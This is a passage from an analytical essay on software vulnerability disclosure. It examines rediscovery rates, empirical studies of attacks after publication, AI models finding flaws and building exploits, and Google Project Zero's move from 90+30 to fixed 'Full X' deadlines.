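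Herr and colleagues used vendors' records to study 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found that 12.7% had been reported by two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

Their first version had put the rate at 15 to 20% a year, a range that CyberScoop reported and people still quote. Herr and Schneier explained the mistake within weeks in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). Google's automatic testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's secret flaws other people were likely to be using.

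The RAND and Harvard figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different events in different populations. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often a second person reported a flaw that the vendor already knew about. Chrome and Android attract many researchers who want rewards and use similar tools. BUSBY's developers wanted flaws that would last, and may have looked in places those researchers did not. Neither count includes attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, noting that critics of secrecy worry most about foreign agencies that rediscover a flaw and keep it secret too.

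### Rediscovery during an embargo

These rates also matter for coordinated disclosure, because an embargo keeps a flaw secret for a while. If a flaw has a constant yearly chance *y* of rediscovery, the chance over *d* days is 1 − (1 − *y*)^(*d*/365). The table compares these estimates with the researchers' measurements. The last row is a guess for a world where many people run capable models on the same code.

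| Flaws | Yearly chance | Computed, 30 days | Computed, 90 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's exploits | 5.76% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.87% in 90 days |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 6.9% in the first month |
| Android | 21.9% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 13.9% in the first month |
| Hypothetical | 50% | 5.5% | 15.7% | |

For Chrome and Android, the constant rate understates the first month's risk about sevenfold, because most second reports arrive soon after the first. Some flaws are easy to find, perhaps because a new tool or a recent code change has exposed them, and several people find those at about the same time. The rest may go undiscovered for years.

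A shorter embargo achieves less when rediscoveries come early. If flaws were rediscovered at a constant rate, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would remove about two thirds of the risk. For Android, it would have removed little more than a third at best, because 13.9% of the flaws had a second finder within a month and only 21.6% within six months. A maintainer would need a fix within days to get ahead of the early finders.

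### The same flaws, found by different models

Nobody seems to have repeated these studies for flaws that AI models find, though maintainers have offered rough figures. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, wrote in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to the company within the embargo period. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, put the share of such duplicates at "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program he works on. That is an impression from one project, but it is well above even the 21.9% that Herr and colleagues found for Android. Like Ozment's figure, it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it.

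The best-documented overlap is in dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses. On 11 May 2026 its maintainer, Simon Kelley, announced six serious, long-standing flaws that affected "pretty much all non-ancient versions", according to the text archived by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident centre. An unreleased Anthropic model had found one of them, which let an attacker make the program hang. OpenAI lists the same flaw among those its Daybreak security programme helped discover.

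The dates in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRYCJNAP · dnsmasq* suggest that Kelley may have known already. Anthropic logged the flaw on 8 April and records his acknowledgement on 21 April, but did not send him its own report until 7 May. EasyTool's *Dnsmasq 6 Critical CVEs* (2026) quotes Kelley's conclusion that, after so many friendly rediscoveries, "long embargoes seem kind of pointless". (PHP had a double discovery of its own later in the year.)

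During a safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers attack up-to-date software for prizes. Five of the six teams due to attack Firefox then withdrew. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to the patch. If that is right, several teams had probably been keeping the same flaw secret until the contest. But the teams might have had other reasons, and OpenAI has an interest in the explanation that makes its model look good.

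Different models may produce different lists. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes tests in which the ranking of models shifted sharply from one security task to the next. The lists therefore probably overlap most when people run the same popular model with similar instructions.

Bagnall still sees a reason for maintainers to coordinate. Models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so he thinks it is now more important for everyone who distributes a program to release the fix at the same moment. This supports a short embargo with a firm end date.

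### Whether a lab's backlog is a stockpile

When a lab doesn't report a flaw it has found, users are left with a known flaw that nobody is fixing, as they were when the NSA kept EternalBlue secret. But the NSA wanted its flaw to stay open and a lab doesn't, so almost none of the reasons for secrecy considered in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process apply to the lab. The remaining reasons for delay are practical. Staff must check the finding, and the maintainer may already have more reports than anyone can handle. These reasons justify holding reports in a queue, provided that the lab keeps working through it.

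The order in which a lab reports flaws matters because some are much more likely to be rediscovered than others. A lab could run weaker, publicly available models over the same code and first report the flaws they also find, since attackers can find those today. A severe flaw that only an unreleased model can find may be safer to leave unreported for a month than a moderate one that anybody could find in an afternoon.

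The labs' collections may already be larger than the NSA's. Herr and Schneier cite an estimate by Columbia University researchers that the agency held between 50 and 250 vulnerabilities in a given year, while Anthropic's unreported candidates number in the tens of thousands, many of them unchecked. At RAND's yearly rate, other people would expose about 14 of 250 flaws in a year, and 576 of 10,000 real ones. If the one-third rate for Samba held more widely, over 3,000 of those 10,000 would have a second finder.

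Theft would do the most harm if the lab had also built exploits. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that its GPT-5.5-Cyber model had produced 24 exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each gives an ordinary user of a machine full control of it. They are less dangerous than EternalBlue because the attacker needs access to the machine first. OpenAI used them to confirm that the flaws were real, and it is withholding the details of flaws still in the disclosure process. But a thief could use an exploit regardless of why the lab wrote it, so the lab should keep each one only for as long as the maintainer needs it.

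## What attacks followed publication: the measured record

Nobody can rerun Slammer or WannaCry with the details kept secret, so since the early 2000s researchers have counted attacks on many flaws before and after publication. Recorded attacks usually rise once a flaw is public, but it is much less clear how much of the rise is caused by publication.

Severe flaws in popular software attract both publicity and attackers, so the most publicised flaws would draw more attacks even if the publicity made no difference. Defenders also seldom recognise an attack on a flaw that nobody has described, so records miss more of the attacks before publication than after it. Both effects tend to make publication look more harmful than it is. The announcement, the patch and the exploit code often appear within days of each other, so it is hard to tell which of them led to the attacks.

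### The attacker's sums

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out a model of the attacker's decision that helps to keep these three events apart. In slightly changed notation, an attack is worth launching if

k × (v × s × (1 − p) − c) > F

The attacker tries k machines at a cost of c per attempt, and each successful break-in is worth v. A share s of machines originally had the flaw, and a share p of those are now patched. F is the fixed cost of getting a working exploit.

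Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 machines at 10 cents each, one machine in five has the flaw, and each break-in is worth $10. Before anyone patches, the attacker makes $1,900 after paying for the attempts, so the attack is profitable if the exploit costs less than that. Once 90% of the vulnerable machines are patched, that amount falls to $100.

After an announcement, more attackers know about the flaw, and some users may switch off the affected software, which lowers s. A patch raises p as people install it, but it can also lower F, because attackers can study it. Published exploit code lowers F further. If reading the patch brings F down to $1,000, attackers have to hurry, because the attack stops paying once a little under half of the vulnerable machines are patched. If published code brings F down to $50, the attack still pays when 90% are patched. So exploit code should matter most for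 the machines that operators patch last.

These effects pull in different directions, and the model can't settle which is larger. Arora and colleagues went on to measure the result.

### Honeypots, 2002–2003

A honeypot is a computer that has no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching it is suspect. The operators of 14 honeypots recorded everything that reached them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Arora and colleagues picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for signs of attacks on them. Because the operators had kept the traffic, the researchers could also look for attacks on flaws that were still secret when it was recorded.

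Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws. Secret flaws drew an average of 0.55 attacks per computer per day, published flaws without a patch 0.45, and patched flaws 0.07. The patched flaws were on average more than two years old, and attackers had probably lost interest in most of them, so these averages alone don't make a case for publishing and patching everything. The researchers therefore looked at how attacks changed over time. The table gives their estimates in attacks per computer per day, and its middle row is a correction.

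| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from one period to the next, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same, with one sign corrected | +0.25 | About 0 |
| Each flaw compared with its own average | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The correction is needed because attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the paper records this as a rise of 1.96. The corrected figure of +0.25 is still fragile, because it would be slightly below zero without the change between the first two periods.

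The estimates in the last row come from a separate regression, which the slip doesn't affect. Arora and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for the time since publication and since the patch. In that model, attacks jump when a flaw is published without a patch, then decline. A patch for a flaw that is already public cuts attacks by about 31 a day in the model, but that is about 70 times the average number of attacks on such a flaw, so the figure is at best evidence of the effect's direction.

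The honeypot data weakly support the view that publication brings more attacks, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many more. The honeypots recorded attempted attacks and did not measure damage, and Arora and colleagues warn that honeypots catch too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones.

### Zero-day attacks on ordinary computers

Someone with a secret exploit usually picks targets carefully and is unlikely to use it on a honeypot. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, instead used records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec antivirus software. With the owners' consent, the software had logged the programs they downloaded, including ones not yet known to be malicious. When Symantec later linked a malicious file to a published flaw, the researchers could look up when the file had first appeared on these computers. They counted a zero-day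 attack if the file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed.

Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known to be zero-days. The attacks had gone on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras give the average as 312 days, although the dates they list for the 18 flaws average 360. The true average is probably higher, because the records begin in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied.

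After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This range compares two different measures, downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards. The earlier count is certainly too low. The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, often because the attackers altered the file from one victim to the next or hid the exploit in a document, which the download log did not cover.

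The researchers may also have overcounted zero-day attacks. They counted one if any file under the same malware label appeared before the flaw's disclosure. If a malware family began to use the flaw only later, its older files would look like early attacks.

Even a 100,000-fold rise would not be a good argument for keeping these particular flaws secret. Rescorla's case for silence depends mainly on the chance that no attacker will ever find the flaw, and attackers had already found all 18. The study can't show how publication affects a flaw that only a friendly finder knows about, which is the usual situation when an AI lab finds one.

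The prospect of disclosure can also affect attacks. Bilge and Dumitras mention that the exploit used against the security company RSA in 2011 was sent to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed, apparently to get as much use out of it as possible while it still worked.

### Full and limited disclosure compared

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) came closer to testing the choice a finder faces. It compared flaws that finders disclosed to everyone at once with flaws they first reported through limited channels, using 2.4 billion alerts from systems that monitor the networks of 960 firms for attacks. Bhattacharya's summary dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

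Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier version of the work, found a slight fall in the total. Ransbotham and Mitra explain in LSE Business Review that attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so an early end suggests that defenders had protected themselves earlier. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

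The harm could have changed even though the total number of attacks did not. If the same number of attacks reaches more firms, more firms risk a first break-in, which probably does most of the damage. But an alert records only an attempt, and a firm that had read the full details may have been better placed to stop it.

Two weaknesses in this evidence may make full disclosure look worse than it is. Finders choose how to disclose, and some publish at once because they believe attackers already have the flaw. Adjusting for details such as a severity score won't account for that. The detection system also raises alerts only for attacks it has been set up to recognize. When a finder reports a flaw privately, early attacks on it may raise no alert, so they seem to start later than they did.

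Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws. They suggest that attackers may take advantage of busy periods, when defenders have to spread their effort. Because of AI models, every month now brings at least as many reported flaws as a busy month did in 2007.

### Whether publication hurries vendors

A rise in attacks could be justified if publication brings fixes sooner, as Schneier argued in 2001. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested whether it does, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors. A journal version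 appeared as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010).

A month is a real gain, but it is much less than the years of delay Schneier complained about, perhaps because few vendors could still count on flaws staying unpublished. The flaws date from 2001 to 2003, and CERT/CC had introduced its 45-day deadline in October 2000. For the flaws CERT/CC handled, the comparison was therefore between immediate publication and publication soon after, which is weak evidence of what vendors would do if they expected no publication.

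The result also depends heavily on how one adjusts for the kind of flaw. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) used the same researchers' data to plot how long flaws stayed unpatched. Publicly disclosed flaws lasted longer than privately reported ones, the opposite of what one would expect if publicity made vendors patch faster. The blog attributes this to finders tending to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fixing the worst flaws first.

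To allow for this, Shape of Code fitted a statistical model and concluded that private reports take 35% longer to fix on average. But that conclusion seems backwards. The model estimates how fast vendors release patches, so a positive coefficient should mean a quicker patch. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are also positive, and Arora and colleagues reported that vendors patched both faster. If this reading is right, private reports got quicker fixes even after the adjustment, as in the blog's raw plot. The model explains only about 15% of the variation, so it is a poor basis for either conclusion.

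The effect of publication on vendors is therefore less certain than people in the disclosure debate often assume.

### What a patch gives away

In the honeypot study, attackers took an average of 40 days to try a flaw that had been published without a patch, and 16 days if the patch came with the announcement. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers learn from patches. But the honeypots recorded on only 58 days in 13 months, so they could easily have missed the first attack on a flaw. The two groups of flaws may also have differed in other ways.

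Vendors released the patch on the day of publication for about 160 of the 328 flaws in the sample, so in those cases nobody can separate the effect of the patch from the effect of publication. The roughly 76 flaws patched later are useful for separating the two, and they gave the contradictory estimates in the last column of the table above.

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reported that the group attributed the year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly weaponizing high-risk flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days. The group's researchers thought attackers might find it easier to have models compare software versions, patches, announcements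 and proofs of concept than to look for new flaws.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploits already patched flaws without human input. One framework doesn't show how common the practice is. But if models can do this work cheaply, F falls soon after every patch, whether or not anybody publishes an explanation, and defenders can change only how fast p rises.

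### What exploit code adds

Nobody has a good estimate of how many attacks result from publishing exploit code. Arora and colleagues included exploit code in their model and found no significant effect, but the test was very weak. They gave almost every attacked flaw its own baseline, which left little for a yes-or-no variable on exploit code to explain. They also counted a written explanation of how to exploit a flaw as exploit code.

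Bilge and Dumitras found release dates for exploit code in public databases for only four of their 18 zero-days, and in each case the code came out within a day of the disclosure. Yet the number of different malicious files using a flaw rose at least 183-fold after its disclosure. So attacks can apparently multiply without anyone publishing exploit code, although the databases may have missed some. Bilge and Dumitras think the main cause was other criminals copying exploits that had already worked in real attacks. An AI lab cannot prevent such copying by leaving exploit code out of its report.

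The effect of exploit code on attacks is hard to study because the code often appears soon after the flaw is disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras cite earlier work by Stefan Frei, who examined three archives of exploits for flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. He found that 94% of the exploits were created within 30 days after disclosure. Defenders and attackers are both busiest in that month, so a rise in attacks after the code appears may be a response to the disclosure itself.

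Householder and colleagues found in 2020 that only a small share of CVE IDs had public exploit code. People tend to write exploits for flaws that are severe, easy to exploit or already in the news, and attackers choose which flaws to use in much the same way.

This is why exploit code can be an excellent warning sign even if it causes few attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by the security organisation FIRST, estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days, based partly on whether exploit code is public. Operators can use the score to decide what to patch first without knowing what causes the attacks. But EPSS was not designed to show whether publishing exploit code causes attacks, which a lab needs to know when deciding whether to publish.

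Litchfield's guess that his code saved Slammer's author 20 minutes is still one of the few direct estimates of what a demonstration contributes, and it covers one expert writing one worm. The answer for a capable model may be smaller, since the model can write the exploit anyway, or larger, since a model can run a working example against thousands of targets. (Experiments on giving models hints bear on this, and a later section describes them.)

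### Flaws attacked before anyone published them

When attackers already use a flaw, publishing it helps defenders far more than it helps attackers. The share of exploited flaws that were already in use at publication varies between lists. *Zero-day exploits hit enterprises faster and harder*, daily.dev's short digest of 2025 figures, reports that nearly a third of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were disclosed.

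Google's counts suggest a much higher share. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports that the group tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025. Greig puts the group's total for flaws both disclosed and exploited that year at 127. If all 90 were among the 127, attackers exploited about seven in ten of those flaws before a patch was available.

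The two shares may both be correct. Zero-days attract investigators, so a list that draws on their work will contain many of them, while a wider catalogue also includes routine attacks on old and minor products. The shares also measure slightly different things, because Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that somebody exploited before a patch was publicly available, and a flaw can be public for weeks without a patch. The group says its numbers may change as people discover past incidents. Those discoveries can only raise the share of flaws that attackers reached first, and there may be many more to make, since Bilge and Dumitras found 11 forgotten zero-days in one company's records.

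In a large share of cases, attackers start exploiting a flaw only after it is published. A lab that finds a flaw nobody is using therefore cannot assume that attackers already know about it.

### The first week

The figures for how soon attacks begin have become alarming, but they come from different populations, so the table does not show a single trend.

| Period | Source | What it covers | When attacks began |
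|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Arora and colleagues | Flaws attacked on 14 honeypots | On average 16 days after publication with a patch, 40 days without |
| 2008–2011 | Bilge and Dumitras | Flaws exploited on Windows computers, leaving out zero-days | Within 30 days of disclosure for 42% |
| 2025 | daily.dev | Exploited flaws | On or before the day of disclosure for nearly a third |
| July to September 2026 | Pogorelec | Exploitation tracked by the security firm Rapid7 | Within a week of disclosure for 71% |

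The last row is from Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Any recent figure of this kind is biased towards fast exploitation, because the slower attacks have not happened yet. A flaw disclosed in August 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 will not lower the 71% until then.

Delays calculated from these dates can also mislead in the other direction, by making attackers look slower than they were. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, warns that catalogues record when somebody listed a flaw as exploited, not when the attacks began.

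Attackers have also been exploiting more flaws. Google counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and the monthly rate rose by about 66%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, presumably compared with the same months of 2025.

Over the same eight months, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. AI models account for some of this increase, but Zero Day Clock notes that published records have also grown because more organisations can now issue CVE IDs. It counts 57,883 new records by the end of August, and Google's 141 exploited flaws are about one in 400 of these. The real proportion is higher, since attackers will exploit some of the others later and some attacks go unseen, but the great majority of published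 flaws lead to no known attack in their first months.

The flaws that models find may appeal to attackers more than the average flaw does. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-found flaws in Google's analysis allow remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run programs on somebody else's machine from a distance. So if attackers turn out to use AI-found flaws more often than others, the type of flaw alone could explain the difference, even if what the labs publish had no effect.

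For a lab's own rules, the first week matters more than the long-run totals. Anthropic generally plans to hold back full technical details for several weeks after a fix. If Rapid7's figure is typical, attackers will start exploiting most of the flaws they ever use well before that period ends, working from the patch, the short notice or their own discovery. Withholding the details can still keep out less capable attackers in the meantime, but it can't give the hospital with the old scanner several weeks without attacks in which to install the update.

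## Google Project Zero's deadline, from 90 days to 30

From 2021 until November 2026, Google Project Zero normally waited 30 days after a fix before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users had time to install the update. Anthropic generally plans to do the same. Project Zero has now dropped the wait because it thinks attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once. The team had changed its rule several times before and published figures on how vendors responded, so readers can check some of its reasoning.

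Before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish the details of a flaw. Project Zero says that in more than a decade of working this way, vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some others. In 2014 the new team began giving every vendor 90 days. It published the details at the deadline, or sooner if the vendor released a fix.

### Two days before the patch

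On 29 December 2014 Project Zero published a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched. According to SecurityWeek, Project Zero published two more in the following weeks, just before Microsoft could release fixes. One of these came out two days before the monthly update planned for 13 January 2015, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Microsoft complained in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

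Microsoft wanted finders to withhold all details until a fix existed, however long that took. It said, without giving numbers, that attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before the fix, and did much worse damage with flaws that finders published first. The comparison is unfair to early publication because Microsoft's policy allowed an early warning when attacks had already begun, and those cases make the flaws published early look more damaging. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) objected that Microsoft, when it dominated the security business ten years earlier, had forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry.

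In February, Google (2015) conceded much of Microsoft's point. It moved deadlines off weekends and US public holidays, and gave vendors up to 14 extra days if they had already scheduled a fix for that period. This grace period would have covered the January case.

Google also reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days. For the 73 flaws filed and fixed since 1 October 2014, the figure was 95%. This second figure makes vendors look faster than they were, because it excludes slow cases that were still open. Only about four and a half months had passed since 1 October, so any flaw filed after mid-November and already fixed must have taken less than 90 days.

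### The 2020 trial and "90+30"

Until 2020, the researcher who found a flaw decided when to publish its details after a fix, which some vendors found unpredictable. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, announced a one-year trial of a simpler rule. Project Zero would publish the details on day 90, whether the vendor fixed the flaw on day 20 or day 90.

Tim Willis hoped that vendors who wanted time for users to update would now fix flaws sooner. He also hoped that vendors would use the full 90 days to find the root cause and related flaws, because too many had been "papering over the cracks". These hopes conflict, since a vendor that spends 90 days on a thorough fix leaves its users no time to install it before disclosure.

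A year later Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches. Vendors also still worried that the team would publish details before most users had updated. The team therefore adopted "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users a further 30 days to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published the details immediately. Willis acknowledged that the extra month would make it harder for defenders to judge their risk, test patches and write detection rules. He expected to shorten both periods gradually, probably starting with "84+28" in 2022, but the team kept 90+30 until November 2026.

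He may have judged the trial too harshly. Schoen (2022) found that the average repair time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, so the largest drop came in the trial year. Part of that drop occurred because the team examined a different mix of vendors' products. With the 2019 mix, the 2020 average would have been about 58 days. Google's products account for about two fifths of the remaining improvement, and Microsoft became slightly slower. The table gives Schoen's figures for the vendors with the most reports.

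| Vendor | Flaws fixed, 2019–2021 | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix | Average in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 | 76 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 | 53 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 | 15 |
| All vendors | 346 | 85% | 61 | 52 |

The samples are small, and Schoen warns that a change in the team's targets could shift the averages as much as a change in vendors' behaviour. Vendors may also treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than other people's, because they know the team will publish.

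As of July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws it had reported to vendors since introducing the two-week grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (about 85%) within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during the grace period, bringing the total fixed in time to 96.9%. The team published the other 60 with no patch available.

### Announcing a report within a week

In July 2025 the team started to disclose the existence of each vulnerability within about a week of reporting it. Willis announced that it would name the vendor or open-source project, the affected product, the filing date and the date the deadline expired, but would still hold back technical details and proofs of concept. The same practice applied to reports from Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities that Project Zero runs jointly with Google DeepMind.

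The early notice was mainly for distributors. Project Zero had been studying chips and their drivers, and had seen chip makers' customers take a long time to get fixes onto people's phones. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap. In the Lantern example, a phone maker that saw the notice could ask Lantern's maintainer about the fix and plan an update around it.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. In 2001 he had argued that vendors can ignore a vague report. These notices are also vague, but each comes with a date for releasing the details, so a vendor gains little by ignoring one.

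His other complaint was that Google benefits when it finds flaws in competitors' products and reduces confidence in them. Ian McKellar, a reader of Schneier's blog, answered that half of the flaws then listed under the new rule were in Google's own products. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that Google spares itself, but Google still has a conflict of interest because it pays the people who choose which competitors to examine.

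### The rule of 13 November 2026

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the present rule, which the team calls "Full X". Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 now. It falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The 14-day grace period has gone, and so has the separate rule for variants of flaws already reported. The early notices continue. A few exceptions remain:

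- If attackers are already using the flaw, the team publishes after 7 days.
- If somebody else has published the details, the team may publish its own. Silvanovich leaves this to the team's discretion, while Project Zero's standing policy commits it to publishing immediately.
- If the vendor asks for earlier publication, the team agrees.
- If publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could prevent, the team may wait longer. It did so for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and it counts five such exceptions in 12 years.

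The next table follows two invented flaws, one that the vendor fixes 20 days after the report and another that takes 80.

| Rule | Details of the flaw fixed on day 20 | Details of the flaw fixed on day 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | Day 50, 30 days after the fix | Day 110, 30 days after the fix |
| Full 90 | Day 90, 70 days after the fix | Day 90, 10 days after the fix |
| Full 60 | Day 60, 40 days after the fix | Day 60, 20 days before the fix |
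| Full 30 | Day 30, 10 days after the fix | Day 30, 50 days before the fix |

The details of quickly fixed flaws can therefore stay secret longer under the new rule than under the old one. Under Full 90, they come out later than under 90+30 if the fix arrives before day 60. Under Full 60, this happens only if the fix arrives before day 30, and under Full 30 it never happens. The details of a flaw fixed in 52 days, the 2021 average, would have come out on day 82 under the old rule and now come out on day 90.

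### Whether a wait after the patch protects anyone

Silvanovich argues that language models have made it pointless to withhold a bug's details for a month after the patch. Attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit so fast that she treats the time as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Withholding the details therefore gives vendors and users a false sense of secrecy, which may lead them to update more slowly.

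Google's evidence from 2026 supports the claim about speed, though not quite a figure of zero. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent had found. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. The case doesn't show whether the attackers worked from the patch or from published details of the flaw. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) is better evidence on that point because it describes a framework that did work from patches.

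If attackers read patches this fast, users of open-source software are at risk even before a fix is released. Schoen traced 75 flaws in the code behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari. On average, the corrected source code became public about 9 days after the report, but users waited another 37 days for a version that contained it. For WebKit, the code behind Safari, the second wait was 61 days. Anyone watching the source code could have studied the fix throughout that wait, whatever Project Zero did with its own report. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes until closer to the release, which seems a better use of secrecy than withholding an explanation afterwards.

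However, this argument favors the team's original rule, which allowed publication on the day of the fix, over Full 90. If details give attackers nothing new once a patch is out, and defenders can use them, the team should publish immediately. Under Full 90, it waits another 70 days when a vendor fixes a flaw on day 20. A vendor can ask for earlier publication, but vendors have mostly asked for later publication.

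The better argument for a fixed date is that nobody has to decide whether a flaw counts as fixed. That can be hard to settle when the code is private, or when a vendor has switched off the vulnerable feature without repairing it. Silvanovich says the team often had to contact a vendor several times about a single flaw before they agreed. The team will still check fixes and tell the vendor if one fails, but the result won't change the date.

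### One deadline for every severity

Project Zero also refuses to give vendors more time to fix less severe flaws. Silvanovich's reason is that severity affects how much a flaw can harm users, but not whether attackers find it.

That is doubtful, because attackers have good reason to look hardest where a flaw would be most valuable, as Ozment noticed of friendly researchers. Even if she is right, the two kinds of flaw aren't equally urgent. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding each of two flaws during the embargo, and one would cause 100 units of damage and the other 5. The expected damage is 10 units from the first and half a unit from the second, so a vendor with one free engineer should start with the first. Under a uniform deadline, the engineer may have to start with whichever flaw was reported earlier.

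A uniform deadline is less of a problem for Project Zero than it would be for most finders, because the team reports only serious flaws with a demonstrated effect on security. It also removes a vendor's incentive to rate a flaw as minor to gain time. But an AI lab that also reported minor flaws under one would be asking maintainers to treat a possible crash as urgently as a possible takeover. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may reasonably treat low-quality reports differently, which matters for labs that send maintainers findings no outside reviewer has checked.

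### Volume, and what the vendors fear

The last argument is that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and negotiating over each one is "quickly becoming unmanageable". A fixed date lets both the team and the vendors automate the process.

The rise in numbers also weakens an older defence of deadlines. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm, partly because it happened so rarely. The team had done it 95 times by July 2025. If it now sends one large vendor three reports a week, and that vendor misses the 90-day mark about 15% of the time, as vendors have since 2015, then without a grace period about 24 of that vendor's unfixed flaws would be published in a year. The number might be lower, since some fixes that arrived during the grace period would presumably have come sooner without it, but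 the deadline will soon be much shorter than 90 days, which could raise it.

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports before it set the schedule. Silvanovich lists three concerns:

- Publishing unfixed flaws sooner could hurt users while vendors are still improving how they repair and deliver software. This was the main worry.
- Vendors might fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of more severe ones that came without a strict deadline.
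- A vendor that could not possibly meet the deadline might stop trying.

The second effect had already appeared under the old rule. Project Zero acknowledged in 2025 that some vendors put its reports ahead of other finders' reports, and hoped the problem would fade as more finders set deadlines. But if every finder sets a deadline, a vendor with too few engineers will still miss some deadlines.

The change is gradual because of these concerns. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy before a fix still has some short-term benefit, although that benefit is shrinking as attackers become more likely to find the same flaws. Vendors have less than three months to prepare for the 60-day stage, then another eleven months for the 30-day one. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, notes that hardware makers may still get extra time.

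At their average 2021 speeds, Apple and Microsoft would both miss a 60-day deadline. Chrome took an average of 29.9 days from report to release between 2019 and 2021, so even a fast team would miss a 30-day deadline fairly often unless it has sped up since.

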